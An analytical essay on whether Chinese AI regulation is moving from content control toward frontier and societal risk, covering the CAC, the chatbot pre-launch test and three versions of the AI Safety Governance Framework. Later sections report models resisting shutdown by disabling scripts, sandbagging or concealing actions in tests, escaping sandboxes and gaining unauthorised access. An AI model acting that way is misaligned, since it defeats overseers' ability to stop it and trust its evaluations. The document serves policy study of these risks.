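# Is Chinese AI regulation moving from content control toward safety and societal harm?

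## Who makes AI rules in China and how binding they are

China has no single AI law and regulates AI mostly through agency rules and technical standards. The first rules, which took effect in 2022 and 2023, dealt mainly with content control, meaning limits on what an AI system may say or show, especially politically prohibited, false or obscene material. Since 2024, Chinese officials and standards bodies have also written about frontier risk and societal harm. Frontier risk is severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a loss of control in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop it. Societal harm is harm to people or social life from something other than prohibited content, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or lost jobs. Whether these documents amount to a shift in regulation depends a good deal on who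 issued each one and what happens to a firm that ignores it.

### The institutions

The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office and is now, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, the executive arm of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. In an interview for Kuo's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, describes the commission as a gathering of the heads of all important party and state bodies, with the CAC as its secretariat. The CAC is therefore both a party office and a state regulator. Accounts differ on how closely it is tied to the party's Central Propaganda Department. The China Media Project, a research group, puts the CAC directly under the department, while Lingua Sinica describes a looser tie,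 through a CAC director who is also a deputy head of the department. Either way, the agency that regulates chatbots is also the internet censor, which partly explains why AI regulation started with content control.

The CAC's authority extends beyond speech, though. In July 2021 it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in New York, and stopped the company from registering new users during the review. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) notes that the CAC cited only unspecified data and national security risks as grounds.

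Two other bodies that matter for AI are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications and manufacturing, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Both belong to the State Council, China's cabinet. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows such ministries and commissions to issue binding departmental rules within their own fields. When a subject crosses several fields, the departments must either ask the State Council for a regulation or write a joint rule, which is why so many agencies sign Chinese AI rules. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2023), six other regulators, including the NDRC, joined the CAC in issuing the generative AI rules of 2023.

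The technical detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes TC260 as an organisation under the CAC. TC260 drafts standards and publishes guidance, but it cannot oblige anyone to follow them on its own. The state's standardisation authority issues recommended national standards, and the State Council approves mandatory ones or delegates the approval.

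The National People's Congress, the national legislature, is the highest rule-making body. It and its Standing Committee make statutes, and only a statute can create a crime. Statutes are also the slowest rules to make, because the Standing Committee normally deliberates on a bill at three meetings before it votes.

### From speech to statute

A leader's speech has the least legal force. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. Xi spoke there about development, safety and international cooperation. The newsletter AI Safety in China treats such sessions as important signals of priorities. Ministries may well act on such a signal, but it doesn't legally bind companies.

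Next are voluntary frameworks, mainly the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 and updated a year later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a toolbox rather than a hard law, and reproduces a CAC announcement that classes the second as a "technical document" of the committee. The framework is useful partly for predicting which standards will follow. Four months after the first version, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025.

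Standards are either recommended or mandatory, according to SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), a translation by a European standards project in China. The state "encourages" firms to adopt recommended standards, which carry the prefix GB/T. Mandatory standards carry the prefix GB, and nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails them. Violators face penalties under product quality and consumer protection law, and an entry in their credit record. The law allows mandatory standards on broad grounds, including human health, the safety of life and property, and national security. Those grounds would seem to easily cover help with a biological weapon, so when TC260 puts such a risk into a framework or a recommended standard, the reason is probably not a lack of legal basis for a mandatory one.

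A recommended standard can still bind companies in practice. Companies must disclose which standards they follow, and a company whose product falls short of a disclosed standard is liable in civil law. The constraint is stronger when regulators use the standard to decide whether a service can launch. Certain public AI services need a security assessment and a filing, meaning that the provider tests its system and registers it with the authorities. If officials judge that test against a recommended standard, a provider that fails cannot lawfully launch. According to the China Media Project, the CAC's test standard for chatbots works this way, and a model must be filed and must pass before it can legally go on the market. A recommended standard that no official tests against remains advice, so the prefix GB/T alone is weak evidence of whether a standard is binding in practice.

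Departmental rules bind nationwide, and the head of the issuing department promulgates them by signed order. Their weakness lies in what they may contain. The Legislation Law bars a department from adding to the obligations of citizens or organisations unless a statute, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, gives it grounds to do so. Each of the main AI rules therefore opens with a list of the statutes on which it rests, the Cybersecurity Law first among them. This matters for newer harms. An agency that wants to impose duties about loss of control needs a hook in higher law, and a statute that mentions AI safety even in general terms may supply one. (The State Council can supply one too, and faster, so the limit is real but not severe.)

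Statutes rank above State Council regulations, which rank above departmental rules. Standards fall outside this legal ranking. Placing mandatory standards just below departmental rules is a convenient simplification, because their outright ban on non-compliant products can restrict a company more than a loosely worded rule.

### The content rules of 2022 to 2025

Four sets of rules are the baseline for measuring any shift. The earliest, on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022 and covers the software that ranks, filters and suggests what people see online. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and display conforming material on front pages and in lists of trending searches. They also forbid providers to generate fake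 news. Services that could sway or organise many people (those with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization") must file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment.

Yet the same rules already held a fair number of duties that have nothing to do with prohibited content:

- Providers may not build algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and minors get further protection against online addiction.
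- Users can switch recommendations off.
- Platforms that dispatch workers, such as delivery riders, must protect their pay and rest and must set up proper algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay and fixing working time.
- Sellers may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices.
- Services for the elderly must take account of their needs and watch for fraud.

The penalties also don't divide neatly between content and other harms. Providers that break the ban on addictive algorithms face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if they refuse to correct the fault or the case is serious. For the duties to workers and the central content duties, the rules set no fine of their own and refer officials to other laws, so the strength of enforcement depends on those laws. DigiChina notes that the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags is missing from the final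 text.

The next rules, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), have been in force since 10 January 2023. They cover "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other machine-made text, sound and images. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text. Providers must keep to the "correct political direction", check users' real identities, and set up a mechanism to dispel rumours when someone uses the service to spread false information. The requirements beyond content control are more limited here, consisting mainly of ordinary data protection and a duty to prompt users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they edit.

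Generative AI services such as chatbots have had their own interim measures since 15 August 2023. The general duties in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) begin with "Core Socialist Values" and a list of banned content, from inciting subversion to obscenity. Later duties include preventing discrimination, avoiding harm to others' physical and psychological well-being, and keeping minors from overreliance or addiction. A provider that breaks the measures faces penalties under existing statutes. If those statutes don't cover the violation, officials can issue warnings and correction orders and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

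Two features of these measures limit their use against frontier risk. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model in-house is exempt. They also require a security assessment only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as the algorithm rules do. That test makes sense for censorship but is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

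The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated material that might mislead the public and hidden labels in file metadata. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), published by AGORA, also requires providers to comply with mandatory national standards. Regulators released one such standard, GB 45438-2025, alongside the measures, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). The measures are a borderline case of content control. They govern output, but because they target deception, even a truthful and politically harmless AI-generated video needs a label.

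The legal rank of the labelling measures is less clear than their usual description as binding rules suggests. The algorithm rules came out as a numbered order over the names of four agency heads, which is the form the Legislation Law prescribes. The labelling measures, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came out as a joint notice asking recipients to "follow them conscientiously". On form alone, they seem to rank slightly below a departmental rule. This may make little difference in practice, since a mandatory standard backs them and providers must submit their labelling material when they file.

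### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including the security of the political order. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that this often makes it unclear which risks a Chinese text is about. The generative AI measures and the labelling measures use the same Chinese term for the assessments providers carry out, but AGORA's English text calls them "security assessments" in the first and "safety assessments" in the second. An English reader could easily take a "safety assessment" for a check on dangerous capabilities, when much of what officials look for is forbidden speech.

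Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, see a convergence on AI safety that is partly imagined, because the chatbot test standard puts violations of socialist values at the top of its list of safety risks. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's publication, goes further and claims that China's official definition ranks regime security above human well-being. That claim seems right about the chatbot standard but too sweeping for later policy. The AI Safety Governance Framework lists both political content and loss of control, so "safety" now covers new risks as well as the old ones. Sheehan and Singer themselves expect content to remain the party's top concern.

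Measuring the trend therefore requires looking at individual duties rather than counting documents with "safety" in the title. Totals for AI standards are even less useful. In August 2026 an MIIT official put the number of key Chinese AI standards at nearly 200, but China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) gives no breakdown by subject, and the total could consist largely of standards for chips and data formats.

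### Which harm, and how much force

Each of these documents can be classified by which harm its duties address (prohibited content, societal harm or frontier risk) and by how strongly it binds. Many address more than one harm, and in those cases the balance of the actual duties matters more than the preamble. The type of document gives a first indication of how binding it is, which should then be adjusted for whether officials test against it, what penalty applies, and whether anyone is known to have been penalized.

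How thoroughly a Chinese AI document covers safety can be a poor guide to how binding it is. The 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and loss of control, and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It covers frontier risk as thoroughly as any Chinese document of its time, but developers can ignore it without breaking the law. By contrast, officials can suspend a service that violates the 2023 generative AI measures, but the first requirement in those measures is that providers control their content.

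## The pre-launch test for chatbots

Many Chinese chatbots need a detailed security assessment before launch. The assessment defines in numbers what officials mean by a safe chatbot, so it is a good place to look for signs of a shift.

The test has two versions. TC260 published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. It supports the interim measures of 2023, and according to SESEC it sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of those measures. The second, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) was one of the two issuers of this standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which have to meet the standard themselves,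 and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard is only recommended, but its introduction lists support for filing and testing as one of its purposes. AI Safety in China (2025) reports that the standard is required in practice, because providers must submit their keyword lists and evaluation datasets when they register.

### Assessment and filing

A provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, the 2024 text requires signatures from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The provider then files through its local cyberspace authority. Companies that build an application on somebody else's filed model register the application with local regulators instead. Both versions of the standard require a new assessment after an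 important update to the model.

The checks start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider must sample it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters the remaining data using keywords, human spot checks or classifiers (models that sort material into categories).

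Two further checks measure how well the filtering worked. Reviewers sample at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of what it covers must be clean. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. It must include 200 keywords for each risk in the political and prohibited group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no minimum for the other risks.

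A companion standard covers data annotation, the labelling of examples that developers use to fine-tune a model. Its final version requires at least 200 safety examples for each risk. According to AI Safety in China, it also lowered the required share of safety annotations from 30% in the draft to 3%, so the drafters were apparently willing to reduce the burden on companies.

### The 31 risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

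| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Frontier risk | 0 | none | 0 |

Eight of the 31 risks concern political or otherwise prohibited content. They include subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Another 21 concern discrimination, business conduct and personal rights, including privacy and harm to someone's physical or mental health. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medical advice and psychological counselling.

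No category covers frontier risk. A provider could write a question about making a nerve agent and place it under terrorism, national security or physical health, but the standard does not require it to.

Political content makes up only about a quarter of the list, which counts against describing the test as pure censorship. But it gets more keywords than any other group, and the political categories, read broadly, can cover a good deal of ordinary speech. The China Media Project examined a set of sample questions that a key body in the drafting helped create and that was marketed as a supplement to the standard. In it, advocacy of human rights could count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a form of terrorism and extremism. The set isn't part of the standard, so it is evidence of how insiders understood the categories rather than of what the text requires.

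### The sampled test and the refusal test

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, in every language and medium the service supports, and updates it monthly. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider chooses the subjects of the other 870.

The provider next draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. It also draws at least 1,000 questions to check automatically, using keywords, classifiers or similar methods. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of answers must qualify in each check. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any processing, so a provider presumably can't reach 90% by adding a filter that hides bad answers from users.

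A separate test covers refusals, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and must cover all 17 risks in the socialist values and discrimination groups. The provider tests the model on a sample of at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The second contains questions the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The provider again uses a sample of at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

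Because of the second bank, a model can't pass simply by refusing anything that touches on politics. It has to discuss Chinese history, and do so acceptably. The China Media Project saw answers similar to what this requirement would produce when it asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek described the government's work to preserve minority cultures and named no programme. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, but also promoted government-sponsored ones. A few questions to three models can only illustrate the pattern, and they don't prove that the test caused it.

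### A worked example

Suppose a provider draws the minimum of 1,000 questions for human review. The reviewers find a listed risk in 82 answers, so 91.8% qualify and the model passes this check. The automated check on a second sample of 1,000 flags 104 answers, so 89.6% qualify. The model must reach 90% on both checks, so it fails on output safety by four answers.

The provider then retrains the model to be more cautious, and a new automated check flags only 70 answers, or 7%. If the human check is still above 90%, the model now passes this part. In the refusal test, it refuses 290 of the 300 questions that it should refuse (96.7%), which is also enough. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions that it should answer (6%). The limit is 5%, or 15 questions, so the model now fails for being too cautious.

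A model can score well overall and still fail every question on one risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on harm to health, a random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that failed all ten and nothing else would score 99%. The stricter refusal test has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 per risk, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 on any one risk, and a model that answered all 12 instead of refusing could still reach a refusal rate of 96%. An average may be a tolerable measure for offensive remarks, but it would be a poor one for help with weapons, where a single useful answer might be enough to do the damage.

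### What happens after the test

A failed item does not automatically end an application. Under the 2024 text, a provider that misses some requirements reports that it "partially" meets them, explains why, and describes how it will meet them later. It may also show that a different measure achieves the same effect. The national standard grades each item as compliant or non-compliant but gives no overall verdict. Neither version sets a minimum score below which officials must reject a filing, so officials have some discretion that the China Media Project leaves out when it describes a test every model must pass.

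Many providers pass the test. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services with a completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. Local regulators had also registered 435 applications built on filed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. This brings the totals to 868 services and 530 applications. Because the figures cover only completed procedures, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate and are weak evidence of how hard the test is.

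Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's July 2026 bulletin, reports that in the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses in AI applications, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than 6 million items of illegal information. The campaign shows that the CAC does act against large numbers of AI products. But the totals don't separate products that lacked a filing from those that broke other rules, so they don't show how strictly officials enforce the pre-launch test.

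Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both versions, doubts that officials can enforce the more demanding parts, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. That doubt seems reasonable for the data checks, which depend heavily on the provider's own records, but less so for the filing requirement, because a public service without a filing is fairly easy to spot.

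### The clause on long-term risks

The 2024 text did mention frontier risk. Chapter 4 required providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also directed their attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

Less than three months later, the draft national standard of May 2024, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), omitted the clause, and so did the final version. The removal is evidence against a steady movement from content control toward frontier risk.

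Little was lost in practice, however, because the 2024 assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so the standard never required a test for anything in the clause. TC260 also covered these subjects again a few months later in its AI Safety Governance Framework, so frontier risk moved from a document tied to the filing procedure to a voluntary one.

### Could the test cover frontier risk?

One view is that the test builds capacity that regulators could later use to address more serious dangers. Hundreds of providers have been through a procedure that involves question banks, random samples, written reports and repeat tests after major updates. The national standard also covers some security risks as well as speech. It requires providers to check models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and to monitor for attacks on the models.

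Some of the institutions involved also have wider interests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, recommends TC260 as a partner on safety standards and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the MIIT, as a partner on evaluations. The academy's test platform covers gender bias and violent content, and apparently also checks a model's answers for "appeals for rights", which the review connects with worries about AI taking over.

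The objection that the test measures only compliant speech is too narrow, because the list of risks also covers privacy, discrimination and bad medical advice. CSET wrote that the May 2024 draft mainly aims to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, a category in which CSET includes defamation and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the party's monopoly on power. A stronger objection is that the test judges whether answers are acceptable, whereas a dangerous-capability test tries to find out what a model could do for a determined user. A model can refuse all 300 sampled questions and still have the knowledge to help such a user once someone has removed its safeguards.

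The capacity argument is therefore stronger on administration than on technical testing. China has a filing procedure that companies already follow, and TC260 could add weapons or cyberattacks to the list of risks when it revises the standard. At the current minimum, the added risk would get 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, and a model could fail all 20 and still pass the test. A useful test would need a separate threshold for the new risks, as refusals already have, and evaluators who know how to probe for dangerous abilities. It would also need to be triggered by something other than a service's influence over public opinion.

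## Frontier risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Every September since 2024, TC260 has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks with advice on reducing them. Comparing the versions is a fairly direct way to see which risks now matter more to the committee and to the CAC, which guides its work.

The first, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), came out on 9 September 2024. TC260 wrote it partly to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese diplomatic proposals on AI. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Companies have contributed to the text. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of version 2.0, and the official release notice for 3.0, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists research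 institutes, businesses and a CAC technical centre as contributors.

### The three versions compared

| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Misinformation | "Information content risks" | Illegal information, including threats to ideological security |
| CBRN misuse | Lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists' access to weapons knowledge; keep sensitive data out of training | Call for agreed norms on catastrophic risks |
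| Cyberattack | General terms | General terms | Easier attacks, outdated defences, and agents that attack on their own |
| Open-weight models | No direct discussion | Flaws that spread to other models; criminals training "malicious models" | Removable safeguards; no way to update every copy |
| Loss of control | Named as a risk | New principle; final decisions for humans; "circuit breakers" | Principle singles out agents; reported cases of models resisting shutdown |
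| Labour | Passing mention of changing views on employment | Falling demand for traditional labour | Effects on social structure |
| Emotional dependence | No separate entry | Dependence on human-like AI | Dependence on robots, and manipulation by them |

The framework covered frontier risk from the beginning. AI Safety in China credited version 1.0 with a "substantial treatment" of it, four months after the draft of the chatbot test had dropped its clause on the subject. The later versions therefore develop an existing concern and don't mark TC260's turn from content to safety.

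Version 2.0 of the framework is more specific about weapons. It warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training. The framework also warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. It proposes excluding sensitive data from training, but this addresses only part of the threat, because a model trained without such data can still look up a dangerous document.

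The opening principles of version 3.0 call for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, reports that the new version includes all the catastrophic risks under discussion in the US Congress and many that American documents leave out.

The passages on open-weight models have improved more clearly. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models, but they were unsatisfied with its only remedy, which was to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from one model to another. Version 3.0 identifies the two problems that matter most for frontier risk, namely that anyone who downloads a model may be able to remove its safeguards, and that the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation.

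The same entry also criticises closed models because the vendor alone designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair. But Chinese companies increasingly promote open weights while the leading American ones keep theirs closed, so criticising both approaches also suits Chinese industry.

The framework's treatment of societal harm changed most in 2025. Version 1.0, a year earlier, had said only that AI was changing traditional views on "employment, fertility, and education". The 2025 version said that demand for traditional labour was falling significantly, that reliance on AI could erode people's capacity to learn and create independently, and that people could become emotionally dependent on human-like systems. The 2026 text returns to emotional dependence in its discussion of robots, where it links companionship and care to emotional manipulation and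 psychological harm.

### Inherent, application and secondary risks

Version 3.0 sorts risks by their origin. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, including the model, the algorithm, the data, and the chips and software it runs on. Application risks arise when people use AI, especially through mistakes, abuse and malice. Secondary risks are AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, along with the possibility that humans lose control of AI.

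An AI agent that manages a hospital's patient records could create all three kinds of risk. If the agent invents a test result, that is an inherent risk. If the hospital gives the agent more access than it needs and the agent opens files it shouldn't, that is an application risk. If hospitals everywhere then stopped hiring records clerks, the effect on employment would be a secondary risk.

Application risks take up about six pages of the Chinese text, against three for inherent risks and two for secondary ones. They now include separate headings for AI agents and for "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the reason in a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Since late 2025, he said, large models have moved from answering questions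 to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does in a computer network can now have effects in the physical world. (Version 3.0 also has a separate appendix on managing agents.)

The entries on cyberattacks follow the same reasoning. The first risk is that an attacker can now use instructions in ordinary language to launch a complex attack, or even to build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The second is that security systems built on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. The third is that, without any human attacker, an agent with a legitimate task may decide that breaking into a system would help, and then do so. In an accompanying box, TC260 writes that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and broken out of test environments.

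### Resisting shutdown and deceiving evaluators

Loss of control appears in all three classes of risk. Among the secondary risks, TC260 describes it broadly as the possibility that AI might one day escape human control. Among the inherent risks, TC260 treats it as a present fault in models. Under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations, it writes that a model pursuing a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

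A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" gives the cases behind this entry, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user ordered a shutdown. They rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable evaluation.
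- Some exploited flaws in the test environment to improve their scores, escaped its isolation and broke into real systems outside it.

The box doesn't name the models, companies or studies, so although it shows that the drafters follow research on loss of control, it is weaker evidence that Chinese institutions have reproduced the results. Still, the move from advice about "extreme situations" to a list of things that models have reportedly done is a real change.

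The AI Safety Governance Framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to control a model, interrupt it, and trust safety evaluations. The difficulty with evaluations matters for China's existing rules, because the pre-launch test for chatbots uses a model's answers to sampled questions to predict how it will answer users. A model that recognises the test could pass it and still answer users differently, and a larger question bank wouldn't solve the problem.

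### Recursive self-improvement and the principle on loss of control

The preface to version 3.0 says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

This is striking in a document written under the CAC's guidance, but it imposes few obligations. The preface sets no threshold at which a developer should slow down and gives no measure of how far the process has gone. It is best read as a sign that the idea has become respectable in Chinese policy.

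The fifth of the framework's five governance principles, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", has more substance. TC260 introduced it in version 2.0 (China Daily, 2025), not in 3.0. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote at the time that it was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. In an appendix to version 2.0, TC260 added that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", so that an operator could halt a system at once.

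In 2026 the principle singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with the stated aim of always keeping AI under human control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, drawing partly on Reuters, adds that the framework recognises that an advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power.

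### How the framework grades a risk

The grade of a risk depends on how a system is used, its level of intelligence, and the scale on which it operates, and precautions should match the grade. OhmyNews describes a five-level scale and lists grading among the additions in version 3.0, but SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and Sheehan and Singer both date grading to 2025. Version 2.0 calls for the regulators of each industry to adapt the scheme to their own fields, so the framework alone doesn't settle the grade of every product.

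Suppose a regional power grid operator uses an AI agent to decide how electricity flows during a heatwave. The use is critical because a mistake could cut power to hospitals. The agent counts as highly intelligent because it plans and acts without an engineer approving each step, and it serves several million households. All three factors raise its position on the scale, so it belongs at or near the top.

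The operator could lower the grade by changing how it deploys the agent. If the agent only recommends a plan and an engineer carries it out, the agent acts with less independence, although the use and scale stay the same. If the operator first tries the agent at a single substation, the scale falls as well. The energy regulator would have to decide whether either change lowers the grade by a full level.

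This approach works well for the power grid, but less well for a model that is dangerous because of what it can do. A laboratory might keep in-house a model that could help someone design a pathogen. The model would have no declared use and hardly any users, so two of the three factors would point to a low grade. The same would be true of an open-weight model that a handful of people download for a bad purpose. A regulator could correct for this by grading models with a very high level of intelligence on that factor alone, but would then need a way to measure dangerous abilities before release.

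OhmyNews similarly contrasts the American debate about how powerful a model is with China's regulation of what AI does. This mostly fits the grading factors, but it is too simple for version 3.0 as a whole, which also covers models hiding abilities from evaluators. That is a property of the model, however it is used.

### What sits beside frontier risk

The opening principles of version 3.0 call promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". They also call preventing and defusing risks the starting point and ultimate aim, so both goals get a kind of first place. The text recommends tolerance toward new technology, including regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision with some room for error. The exception is a safety bottom line, under which officials should act promptly on risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security,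 or human survival and development.

After version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer judged that China gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice. They also thought the growing technical detail might be giving substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. Version 3.0 supports both judgements.

The framework also retains content control, which shapes even some of the technical entries. One entry covers attackers who insert malicious instructions to get a model past its safeguards, and it lists the harm as the output of illegal information. That could include instructions for a weapon, but it would equally include banned political speech. The entry on poor training data also lists illegal output as a harm. OhmyNews also lists illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and information cocoons, in which people see only what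 suits them.

The entry on export controls is the oddest, at least to a foreign reader. TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to block the AI supply chain, which puts supplies of chips, software, tools and services at risk. It classes this as an inherent risk, a category reserved for defects of the technology, though a foreign government's decision to withhold chips is not such a defect. According to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

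Entries such as supply interruption are a reason to be careful with claims about how many risks the framework covers. An interruption might well make an AI service less reliable, and it counts as a safety risk under the broad meaning of *anquan*. But reducing that risk means securing more chips for Chinese developers, which, taken alone, would make frontier models easier to build.

### Wang Lihong's remarks

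Two weeks before the release of version 3.0, a CAC official publicly raised many of the same concerns. Wang Lihong, deputy head of the agency's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told a press conference on 1 September 2026 that the rapid spread of AI was creating five major security challenges. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists them as inherent technical weaknesses, the control of models, AI agents, misuse and "technological hegemony".

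Wang said that recent incidents at several large technology companies had exposed the risk of losing control of frontier models. During safety tests, some models had escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and gained unauthorised access to production systems. Wang also said that the newest models' ability to find software vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence.

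Wang's remark about agents is the most relevant to a shift away from content control. Wang said that as AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the risk moves from harmful content to autonomous action. Wang speaks for the CAC, which wrote the content rules, so the agency evidently recognises that filtering a chatbot's output does little to restrain an agent with access to a company's files. This doesn't imply that the CAC intends to loosen its control of content. Wang also mentioned illegal and harmful content, along with falling demand for traditional labour and easier access to ethically risky research in biology and genetics.

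In discussing technological hegemony, Wang accused some countries of using their influence over public opinion to produce misleading test reports that discredit other countries' models. Some foreign tests may be unfair, but a regulator that treats unwelcome results as a hostile act will find it harder to learn from them.

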